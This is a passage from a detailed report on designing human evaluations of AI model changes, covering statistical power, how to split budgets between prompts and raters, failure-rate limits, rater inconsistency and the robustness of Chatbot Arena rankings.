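| Unlimited prompts × 3 raters | Unlimited | 0.183 | 38% |
| 150 prompts × 10 raters | 1,500 | 0.115 | 74% |
| 150 prompts × 20 raters | 3,000 | 0.089 | 92% |
| 175 prompts, each with its own rater | 175 | 0.093 | 90% |

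Three reused raters can't reach 90% power even with unlimited prompts, because the differences between them add 2 × 0.05/3 = 0.033 to the variance, almost four times the total variance that 90% power allows. Even then, a study needs at least 12 raters. The 38% limit is optimistic because it applies only if the variance components are known. If the researchers have to estimate the variation between raters from the three raters' average gains, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30 and the maximum power falls to about 17%.

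The design with a new rater for each prompt is also less sensitive to a wrong guess about the variance components. If σ²(cr) is really 0.10, its power falls only from 90% to 88%, while the power of the 150 × 20 design falls from 92% to 75%. It is easy to analyze, because the scatter of the 175 differences gives the standard error directly. But it cannot measure agreement between raters, so it is a poor choice for a G-study.

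Recruiting 175 people to judge one prompt each is often impractical. If each rater judges seven prompts that nobody else sees, two differences from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05/0.75 = 0.067. The design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.067 = 1.4, so the study needs 175 × 1.4 = 245 prompts, split among 35 raters. Both designs require the same person to score both versions. If different people score them, rater severity no longer cancels, and with the components given earlier the study needs about 234 prompts and 468 raters.

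Real components may be larger than the invented ones. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated realistic values from several large rating datasets. It also surveyed papers from a major language-processing conference in 2019 and found that the most common design had three raters and 100 items. With the variance typical of most of the rating datasets, this design had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. The median study in the later review by Mei and colleagues also had three raters.

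Researchers who have no formula for their design can estimate its power by simulation. In the procedure that Card and colleagues recommend, the researchers:

1. choose an effect size and plausible variances for prompts, raters and their interactions;
2. generate an artificial dataset of the planned size;
3. apply the test they intend to use on the real data;
4. repeat this many times and count how often the result is significant in the right direction.

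A simulation can also include features that the variance formula ignores, such as the fact that ratings on a 1-to-5 scale cannot go above 5. Its assumptions are hard to choose. For example, *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, a psychology tutorial, describes an online calculator that requires an effect size and six shares of variance. Even small shares can matter a great deal, as σ²(cr) does in the invented example. Card and colleagues therefore advise calculating power for a range of plausible values rather than a single guess.

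### Rare failures

Average scores can be fairly precise with a few hundred ratings, but failure rates require many more. If a model produces no failures in 100 responses, the rule of three mentioned earlier puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. The 3% limit is one-sided and allows 5% error at the upper end. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% there, which raises the limit to 3.6%. A single failure in the 100 responses would raise the one-sided limit to about 4.7%.

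The rule is easy to apply but has little power. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 prompts without a failure. For a model to have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about 0.1%. A developer who expects a failure rate of 1% and wants to show that it is below 3% needs about 440 responses, with no more than seven failures.

Showing that an alignment change has reduced failures takes a larger study. If the old version's failure rate is p₁ and the new version's is p₂, the number of independent responses for each condition is

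n = 3.24² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 4% to 2%, this gives 10.5 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004, or about 1,500 responses from each version. The researchers would then expect roughly 61 failures from the old version and 30 from the new one. With 100 responses from each, they would expect four and two, and even five failures against none would not be significant (P ≈ 0.06 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

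Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, depending on how much the versions' failures overlap. If the new version fails only on prompts where the old one also failed, about 500 prompts are enough. If half of the new version's failures are on prompts that the old version handled safely, the study needs about 1,000. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

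Rating errors further increase the number of responses needed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a rater catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. With one such rater per response, the observed rates would be 8.4% and 6.7% instead of 4% and 2%. Most of the flagged responses would be false alarms, and detecting the smaller gap would take about 5,100 responses from each version. For rare failures, checking every flagged response a second time may be a better use of effort than rating more responses.

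### Showing that nothing got worse

Suppose the invented study of 20 prompts and three raters finds that a safety change lowered helpfulness by 0.05 points. The standard error is 0.26, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.47. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the study cannot rule out a loss of half a point.

The procedure described earlier, in which the 95% interval must exclude a loss as large as the declared margin *m*, is called a non-inferiority test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an evaluation of models that make automated decisions, explains that this is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. If the true difference is zero, 90% power requires a standard error of at most *m*/3.24. With the invented components and a separate rater for each prompt, a margin of 0.2 points requires about 395 prompts, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 1,580.

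Those numbers are minimums because they assume the change did no harm. If the true loss is 0.1 points and the margin is 0.2, the study has to distinguish values only 0.1 apart, so it also needs about 1,580 prompts. A developer who expects a small, tolerable loss should include it in the calculation.

The margin should depend on what users or the developer can tolerate. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends linking it to something concrete, such as a service agreement, instead of choosing a round number. *Safety Under Scaffolding* points out that its own margin of 2 percentage points means something different for a score of 98% than for one of 70%. This is especially important for failures, because a rise in harmful responses from 2% to nearly 4% would fall within such a margin despite almost doubling their number. Ruling out a rise from 2% to 3% would take about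 4,100 responses from each version.

Even a precise comparison of averages does not show that two versions of a model behave alike. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studied models compressed to make them cheaper to run. In 1,707 comparisons, the share of test items that one version got right and the other got wrong was typically about five times the difference in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy, the two versions got different items right. An alignment change could similarly fix some harmful responses and introduce as many others, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Developers should therefore report how many prompts got better responses and how many got worse ones, as well as the difference between the averages.

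Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance. For two versions that disagree on 14% of items, the paper recommends 2,164 items to test equivalence within 2 points in either direction, with 80% power and a 5% error rate for each of the two one-sided tests. That is too few, because each test has an 80% chance of success but both must succeed to show equivalence, which happens only 60% of the time when the true difference is zero. Reaching 80% power takes about 3,000 items. Singh's figure is correct for a non-inferiority test at the same 5% level, which only has to rule out a loss.

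### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

A small study can only produce a significant result if its estimate is large. With a standard error of 0.26, the estimated gain must be more than 0.52 points. If the true gain is 0.3, every significant improvement will overstate it by at least 70%. These estimates will average about 0.67 points, more than twice the true gain. The same happens with preferences. If 65% of people prefer the new model and 25 people take part in the study, at least 18 (72%) must choose it for the result to be significant.

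A significant result can also point in the wrong direction. If the true gain is only 0.1 points, about 7% of such studies will find a significant difference, and one in seven of those will favour the old version.

Medicine provides an estimate of how common this is. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, analysed the main results of 23,747 clinical trials. They inferred the distribution of true effects from the distribution of observed ones, and then calculated how much a significant result would overstate the truth on average:

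| Power for the true effect | Average exaggeration when significant |
|---|---|
| 13% (the median trial) | 2.90 times |
| 41% | 1.55 times |
| 85% | 1.09 times |

Most of these trials probably had enough power to detect the effect their planners hoped for, but many treatments worked less well than that. Alignment changes may well fall short of expectations in the same way, although medical data can't be used to estimate the size of the problem in AI. Van Zwet and colleagues propose shrinking each estimate towards zero by an amount based on the results of similar studies. Doing this for alignment would require a large collection of past human evaluations with published standard errors, which few papers report.

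A developer can also repeat the comparison with new prompts and new raters, and report the second estimate whatever it is. The first study then only determines which change to test properly, so its exaggeration does not affect the final figure.

### Minimum designs

The study sizes below assume 90% power and a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, or a one-sided rate of 2.5% for non-inferiority tests. The limits on a single failure rate are one-sided at 95% confidence. The rows for average ratings use the invented variance components, which researchers should replace with estimates from a similar study.

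| Claim | Minimum design | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| These raters scored the new version higher on these prompts | Any size | No conclusion about other prompts or raters |
| People prefer the new version, with a true share of at least 60% | 263 decisive judgments | New prompt and new rater for each judgment |
| The same, with a true share of at least 55% | 1,051 decisive judgments | As above |
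| Average rating is higher, with a true gain of at least 0.3 points | 175 prompts, each with its own rater, or 150 prompts × 20 shared raters | Same rater scores both versions; prompts and raters represent the intended populations |
| Failure rate is below 3% | 100 responses with no failures | Independent prompts; raters miss no failures; passing is likely only if the true rate is near 0.1% |
| Failure rate is below 1% | 299 responses with no failures | As above, but the true rate must be near 0.04% |
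| Failure rate has fallen, with a true drop from 4% to 2% | About 1,500 responses per version | Independent responses; no rating errors |
| Helpfulness has not fallen by 0.2 points or more | About 395 prompts, each with its own rater | True difference is zero; margin declared in advance |
| Failure rate has not risen from 2% to 3% or more | About 4,100 responses per version | True rates are equal; independent responses; no rating errors |

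## More prompts or more raters for the same budget

A budget of 300 judgments could cover one rater on each of 300 prompts or ten raters on each of 30. Published findings on which is better seem to conflict. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found that rankings of translation systems were more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings and half as many documents. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, concluded that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are often too few. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that the smallest sufficient budget almost always included more than ten ratings per item.

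Most of the conflict between the studies comes from differences in what they were designed to estimate, and the rest comes from how often the same raters reappear.

### Stable rankings of translation systems

Riley and colleagues used ratings by professional translators, who marked the errors in translations of 181 English documents. The data cover 15 sources of German translations and 13 of Chinese ones, including one human reference for each language. Three raters scored every translation of a given document. The researchers could therefore simulate smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and then check whether studies with the same design agreed. Their measure, the stable ranking probability, works as follows:

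1. Simulate many studies with the same design.
2. In one study, list every pair of systems whose scores differ significantly.
3. Check whether another study puts all of those pairs in the same order, significantly or not.
4. Repeat this for every ordered pair of studies and report how often the whole list holds up.

The German results were roughly twice as stable when the same rater scored every system's translation of a document as when translations were assigned freely. Having one person score both versions of a chatbot works the same way, because the rater's severity cancels out when the scores are compared.

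The researchers also tried normalization, which adjusts for raters' habits after the scores are collected. The most successful version subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided the result by the rater's standard deviation. This helped most when the design was poor, for example when different raters scored different systems. If each rater scores both versions of a chatbot, subtracting the average does not change the comparison. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives more weight to raters who use little of the scale, but the result is no longer in points.

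Riley and colleagues compared rating each document once with rating it twice, keeping the total number of ratings the same. The single-rated studies were consistently more stable in both languages. The measure counts a study with no significant differences as perfectly stable, because nothing in it can be contradicted. Double rating halves the number of documents, which probably makes significant differences rarer, so the measure should have favoured it, but it was still less stable.

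### Why an average favours more prompts

The variance formula explains this result. Call it a paired judgment when one rater scores both versions' responses to a prompt. Suppose a study has *m* paired judgments, *K* raters per prompt and n_r raters in total, who share the work equally. The number of prompts is then *m*/*K*, and

Var(difference) = 2[K·σ²(cp)/m + σ²(cr)/n_r + σ²(cpr,e)/m]

*K* appears only in the first term, and raising it always increases the variance. With a fixed number of judgments and a fixed group of people, one rater per prompt is therefore the best design for estimating an average difference. These are the standard errors for 300 paired judgments with the invented components used earlier (0.20, 0.05 and 0.50):

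| Raters per prompt | Prompts | 3 raters in total | 10 raters in total | 30 raters in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.195 | 0.121 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.202 | 0.132 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 30 | – | 0.163 | 0.141 |
| 30 | 10 | – | – | 0.216 |

With three raters, it hardly matters whether they overlap. Recruiting more people helps far more than rearranging the work of the same three.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, reached the same conclusion with crowdworkers. Sixty people judged summaries of 100 news articles for coherence, and another study of the same size covered repetition. Three people rated each summary. The researchers sampled smaller studies from these ratings. For the same number of judgments, one rating per summary matched the full study's scores at least as well as several did, and usually better. Raters agreed poorly on individual summaries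 (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 to 0.43), but random halves of a study with no raters or articles in common gave system scores that correlated at 0.91 or higher.

Steen and Markert also simulated what happens when the same three people judge all 100 articles and the analysis treats their judgments as independent. Systems of equal quality then appeared significantly different in about 40% of studies, instead of 5%.

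*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a related theorem about using human labels to compare the accuracy of two binary classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. If each label is correct with probability *q*, taking the majority of three labels per item increases the expected gap between the classifiers by a factor of 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1.5. Spending the same labels on three times as many items is better because it reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The full proof holds for large budgets, and a numerical search over billions of smaller cases found no exception. The theorem assumes that label errors do not favour the worse classifier and that new items cost almost nothing.

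### The simulations that favour more raters

Homan and colleagues asked how many ratings are necessary to tell a perfect model from a slightly damaged one. The models in their simulations rate items themselves, for instance by scoring how toxic a comment is. The simulator follows these steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, describing how average ratings vary between items and how much people disagree about each item.
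2. Draw *N* items and *K* ratings of each from a simulated human panel, called the gold panel.
3. Draw *K* ratings per item for model A from the same distributions, so that A matches the panel.
4. Do the same for model B, but first shift each item's mean by a random amount between −ε and +ε.
5. Measure how much further B is from the panel than A. One measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean rating of an item and the panel's.
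6. Mix A's and B's ratings and redraw both models from the mixture, to see how large a gap chance alone produces.
7. Repeat this many times to find the smallest *N* × *K* with a P value below 0.05.

With ε = 0.1, the smallest sufficient budget for mean absolute error ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings across seven datasets. In six of them, that budget used 100 ratings per item. Homan and colleagues' results also show 100 ratings per item in the same six datasets for a different measure, the share of items on which A is closer to the panel, although they say this measure favours more items over more ratings per item.

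Extra ratings per item help with mean absolute error because it depends on the shift in each item separately. If ratings of one item have standard deviation σ and each item gets K ratings, the gap between a model's average and the panel's has a standard deviation of s = σ√(2/K) by chance alone. A small shift δ adds only about 0.4δ²/s to the expected error, and this increase grows with √K. For a fixed total number of ratings, the noise in the final average barely depends on K, because fewer ratings per item make each item less precise but allow more items. Quadrupling the ratings per item therefore roughly doubles the signal relative to the noise, until s is about as small as δ. Measuring an average gain doesn't require extra ratings per item, since even single ratings reflect it in full.

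*Forest vs Tree* extends the simulator to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Each item has its own probabilities for the labels. Model A uses the same probabilities as the panel, while model B's are a mixture of those probabilities and random noise, with ε as the share of noise. Accuracy compares each model's most common label for an item with the panel's. Total variation compares the full distributions by adding up the differences in how often each label occurs. These are the smallest sufficient budgets at ε = 0.3, with the number of items calculated from the other two figures:

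| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Per item | Items | Total variation: ratings | Per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

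The advice to use more than ten raters comes mostly from measures like total variation. For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five datasets. Extra ratings can even hide the damage to model B, because its most common label is often still correct, and a vote over many responses recovers that label.

Korn and Welty (2026), who also co-wrote the paper, draw a similar distinction in a blog post, *Building better AI benchmarks*. They recommend more items for checking a model against the majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion. This agrees with Riley and colleagues, who also wanted to know which systems were better on average. Korn and Welty's more general warning that one, three or five raters per item are often too few fits the accuracy results less well.

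Even measuring the range of opinion does not always require a large panel for every response. Suppose raters flag 10% of a model's responses as unsafe. This could mean that one rater in ten objects to any given response, or that every rater objects to the same tenth of the responses. Single ratings cannot distinguish these cases. With two raters per response, both would flag the same response 1% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, so a few hundred responses rated twice would be enough to tell the cases apart.

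Larger panels help answer questions about particular responses, such as which ones a substantial minority considers dangerous. If 30% of people would object to a response, the standard error of the estimated share is 20 percentage points with five raters and 7 points with 40.

### Do simulated perturbations resemble alignment changes?

The simulated damage differs from a real alignment change in at least three ways. Most importantly, it doesn't have to make the model better or worse on average. Homan and colleagues' random shifts cancel out across items. In *Forest vs Tree*, adding 30% noise to the toxicity data leaves the overall shares of the two labels at about 51% and 49%. A developer comparing average ratings would correctly find almost no difference, however many raters took part.

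Real changes usually combine an average effect with variation between prompts. In the invented example, the average gain is 0.4 points and the variance of the gain between prompts is 0.40. The mean squared effect on a prompt is 0.4² + 0.40 = 0.56, and the average gain accounts for 29% of it. In Homan and colleagues' simulator, the average gain would account for none of it. Their results therefore help in judging whether a change altered the model's behaviour on individual prompts, but are of little use for estimating how many ratings would show an average improvement.

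The simulations also spread the damage across all the items, which is why six or eight items, and in one case a single item, can be enough for total variation. But an alignment change may affect only a narrow set of requests. If it affects 5% of prompts, a random sample of eight will contain none of them 66% of the time, even with 120 raters per prompt.

Finally, the simulated models produce ratings, whereas a chatbot produces responses for people to rate. Chatbot evaluations usually have no gold panel to match, and a higher score is better. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to model the ratings each chatbot receives, which would require a different measure, but they do not test this. *Forest vs Tree* acknowledges that it tried no other kinds of noise and did not validate its results with newly collected data.

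Riley and colleagues' evidence is closer to an alignment comparison because it consists of real ratings of real systems' outputs, but those outputs are translations and the raters are trained professionals. Raters of chatbot safety may disagree more, and two versions of one chatbot may differ less than translation systems from different developers. Greater disagreement alone would not reverse the advice, though, because *K* multiplies only the condition × prompt variance in the formula above.

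### When the same raters reappear

In a crossed study, the number of raters per prompt is also the total number of raters. Increasing it brings in new people, which can outweigh the cost of using fewer prompts. For a fixed number of paired judgments *m*, minimizing the variance gives

K = √[m·σ²(cr)/σ²(cp)]

With 300 judgments and the invented components, this is about 9 raters and 33 prompts. The table of standard errors shows the same pattern, with the standard error falling from 0.202 when three raters all judge 100 prompts to 0.163 when ten all judge 30. If the ten raters instead divided 300 prompts among themselves, it would be 0.121.

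The simulators in the previous studies don't account for this because they draw new ratings for each item independently. The later study by Pandita and colleagues resamples real people instead. Every rater in DICES judged every conversation, so the researchers could draw a set of raters once and keep their judgments across all the conversations. With 30% of model B's labels replaced at random, finding a significant difference took 5,000 ratings using accuracy and 1,000 using mean absolute error. The best designs had 40 and 100 raters per conversation, respectively.

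Those budgets were no larger than the ones needed with new raters for every conversation, although the P value for accuracy was higher (0.045 against 0.019). With 20% of labels replaced, the difference was much clearer. Accuracy needed 25,000 ratings to reach significance with new raters for every conversation, and did not reach it even with 50,000 when the same raters judged every conversation.

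The crossed design partly explains the preference for 40 or 100 raters, because one rating per conversation would mean a single rater for the whole study. It can't be the only reason, since 40 raters per conversation was also best for accuracy when the raters changed each time. *Forest vs Tree* used the same dataset and a similar 30% perturbation, and found that 1,000 single ratings were enough. These different results suggest that the exact budgets depend heavily on the simulator.

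In the toxicity data, keeping each batch of comments with its own raters increased the required budget fivefold when the measure was accuracy, but one rating per comment was still best. For mean absolute error, the required budget doubled and the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20.

### When prompts and ratings have different prices

So far the budget has covered only judgments, leaving out the cost of prompts and recruitment. The price of a judgment also varies enormously. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students received $75 each and together provided 10,800 labels, at about 2 cents per label. Labels from expert oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* (2026). At that rate, a six-minute paired judgment costs $50.

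Let *c* be the cost of a new prompt and both versions' responses to it, *s* the cost of a paired judgment, and *h* the cost of recruiting and training a rater. The total cost and the variance are

Cost = c·n_p + s·m + h·n_r

Var(difference) = 2[σ²(cp)/n_p + σ²(cpr,e)/m + σ²(cr)/n_r]

In the cheapest design for a given precision, an extra dollar reduces the variance by the same amount whether it buys prompts, judgments or raters. For prompts, that reduction is 2σ²(cp)/(c·n_p²), and the other two have the same form. Setting the three equal gives

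Raters per prompt = m/n_p = √[(c/s) · σ²(cpr,e)/σ²(cp)]

Judgments per rater = m/n_r = √[(h/s) · σ²(cpr,e)/σ²(cr)]

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) gives an equivalent of the first formula for medicine, where researchers choose between more therapy groups and more patients per group. A prompt corresponds to a therapy group, and a rating to a patient.

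When the formula gives less than one rater per prompt, the best number is one. With the invented components it becomes √(2.5*c*/*s*), and a second rater is worth paying for only if a new prompt costs more than about 0.8 times as much as a paired judgment. The following invented prices show the cost of detecting a gain of 0.3 points with 90% power, using the best number of prompts and raters in each case:

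| Prompts and raters | Prompt | Paired judgment | Recruiting a rater | Total: 1 rater per prompt | 3 per prompt | 10 per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages, crowdworkers | $0.20 | $1 | $5 | $470 | $580 | $1,030 |
| Specialist-written attacks, crowdworkers | $40 | $1 | $5 | $8,000 | $4,700 | $3,800 |
| User messages, specialist raters | $0.20 | $50 | $100 | $15,500 | $21,800 | $42,000 |

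For ordinary messages, one rater per prompt is cheapest, whether the raters are crowdworkers or specialists. Ten raters per prompt make sense when each prompt is expensive to write and cheap to judge. A study with ten raters per prompt would have about 67 prompts and 94 raters, each judging about seven prompts. Long conversations can also be expensive to create, but every additional rater has to read the whole conversation. That reading time is part of *s*, so it lowers the best number of raters per prompt.

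The exact number of raters per prompt matters little. In the example with specialist-written attacks, using 5 or 20 instead of 10 would add only about 7% to the total cost. Misjudging the size of the variance components is more serious, because it can leave the study too small. Candel and van Breukelen recommend planning for the worst plausible values, which guarantees the intended power if the true values fall within the expected range.

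A pilot can narrow that range, but only if more than one rater scores some of the prompts. If every prompt has a single rating, researchers cannot tell whether one was the right number. Dorner and Hardt advise collecting several labels for each item in a small sample, using the disagreements to improve the instructions, and then switching to single labels for the main study.

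## Reliability found in human preference comparisons

How large a preference study needs to be depends partly on how consistently people choose one response over another. The usual reference points come from three early projects that trained chatbots on human preferences. In 2022, OpenAI reported that the people who compared responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time. A second group, whose choices were not used for training, agreed about 77% of the time. The same year, Anthropic reported that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time on its helpful-and-harmless data. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 measured agreement with a coefficient that corrects for chance, which ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models were close in quality.

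If each side wins about equally often, agreement of 63%, 73% and 77% corresponds to kappas of about 0.26, 0.46 and 0.54.

Recent figures are similar. *SHARD* reports a kappa of 0.48 for helpfulness, within that range. In a related task, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* had nine people judge which of two countries each of 50 responses favoured. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.38, but the average of all nine judgments had an ICC of 0.85, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Chatbots have improved greatly since 2022, but this has not clearly made people agree more about their responses. Two good responses may well be harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

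These coefficients combine differences between people with each person's own inconsistency, which only repeated judgments by the same person can separate.

### The same person asked twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people prefer a chatbot's responses when it can draw on stored facts about them. The 87 participants compared pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both responses, one with access to the stored facts and one without. Participants rated each pair on a five-point scale from one response being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle.

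Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices:

| Original preference | Preferred the same response again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Some of the 24 mismatches may be moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. The sample is also small, so even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for the overall consistency rate would run from 57% to 79%. Consistency was 15 points lower for slight preferences than for strong ones, with an interval from about −7 to 37. People may plausibly be less consistent about slight preferences, but ten participants are too few to establish this.

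In a simple model, each person leans towards one response and picks it with probability *q* each time. If they judge the same pair twice, their choices match with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A match rate of 68% would therefore mean that *q* is 0.80, so one choice in five would go against the person's leaning. These slips favour neither AI model, but they multiply the preference margin by 2*q* − 1, or 0.6. If 60% of people lean towards the new AI model, only 56% of judgments will favour it, and detecting that with 90% power takes about 730 judgments instead of 263.

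People's own inconsistency also limits how often they agree with each other. Under the same model, two people with identical leanings would agree only 68% of the time. The early agreement rates of 63% to 77% are therefore weaker evidence of real differences in taste than they seem. The comparison is loose, though, because the InstructGPT raters did a different task with different responses.

The researchers responded by training and testing their preference model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one side. This is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but it could be a serious mistake in a before-and-after study, because an alignment change that makes most responses slightly better would produce mostly slight preferences.

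### Different scores for identical responses

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't express a preference at all. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train models on human preferences.) They borrow the idea from survey research, where people asked the same political question months apart often give unrelated answers.

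Researchers analysed two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. They looked for cases in which one person had rated very similar material twice, and counted the pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

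The PRISM figures are hard to reconcile. The average gap across all pairs was 23.7 points. If 80% of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by at least 58 points on average, yet the inconsistent pairs with identical content differed by only 35. The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. The real share of pairs that differed by 15 points or more could therefore be well above 20%.

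For 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were exactly the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by cause:

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the answer depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
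| Measurement artifact: the rater misread or misunderstood | 4 | A response that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A response agreeing that no insurrection leader can be a good person got 63 and 85 |

This classification can't show how reliable PRISM ratings are. The researchers selected the 44 cases for having gaps of at least 15 points, and the paper does not report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The cases also may not be independent, since the three scores for one greeting make three pairs. Even if all 44 were independent, the share of non-attitudes could be anywhere from about 42% to 71%.

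Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency about generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude rather than a constructed preference. Their definitions almost guaranteed this result, because they distinguish the two by whether the content gives a rater anything to have a preference about. Someone who scores a greeting 50 on one day and 100 on another may only have changed how they use the scale. In a side-by-side comparison, such a change would affect both responses and might leave the choice the same. Unstable scores are therefore weaker evidence against preference studies than the reversals in the memory study.

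The PluriHarms analysis tested whether wording affects ratings, using three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to have the same meaning. In 17% of the 281 paired ratings, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version. Three pairs are far too few to estimate how common this is. But if wording affects ratings of responses in the same way, an alignment change that altered only a model's phrasing could look like a change in safety.

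In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is a bias towards leniency and not just noise. Part of this pattern could be a ceiling effect, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In that case, filtering raters by consistency would select the strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves the models trained on the data.

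### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two of 57,477 human votes changed the top-ranked model in a Chatbot Arena dataset, even though that many votes should average out most of this inconsistency.

The Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a score θ. The probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

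P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / [1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)]

Trying every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues used an approximation:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes.
2. Take two models that are close together and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

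The last step confirms every reported reversal, although the method can miss others. In the Arena data, the two votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved it above GPT-4-0125-preview. A loss with a probability near zero under the Bradley–Terry model lowers a model's score about twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model.

This sounds like a devastating result, but much of it follows from the size of the dataset. Consider two models with *n* votes between them and no ties, where the leader's margin over an even split is δ. The leader has 2δ*n* more wins than its rival, so removing that many wins produces a tie. The standard error of the leader's share is 1/(2√*n*), which puts the lead at *z* = 2δ√*n* standard errors. The number of votes to remove is therefore

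k = z√n

A lead that is only just significant (*z* = 1.96) disappears after removing 20 of 100 votes, or 20%. With 57,477 votes, it takes 470, which is only 0.8%. A small percentage is normal for a large dataset. Dividing the number of removed votes by √*n* gives a fairer comparison, and the last column does this for some of the human-vote datasets that Huang and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Votes removed | Total votes | Share | Approximate lead in standard errors |
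|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% | 0.01 |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% | 0.16 |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% | 0.18 |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% | 0.39 |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% | 1.6 |

The last column is too low because many votes don't involve either of the top two models. If only a tenth of the votes did, the values would be about three times as large, and most of the leads would still be far from significant. The top two models in Chatbot Arena were practically tied, and an ordinary confidence interval for the difference would have shown this too.

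Huang and colleagues also found datasets in which one model was the sole leader in a ranking based on confidence intervals until they removed a few votes. The formula predicts this for results near the significance threshold. A lead of 2.2 standard errors over 10,000 votes stops being significant after the removal of about 24.

MT-bench was the most robust of the AI leaderboards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert raters and carefully written prompts. They may be right, but a wide gap in quality between its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, would make the ranking robust even with ordinary raters and prompts. In the two-model case, the share of votes that must be removed to change the ranking is 2δ, which grows with that gap.

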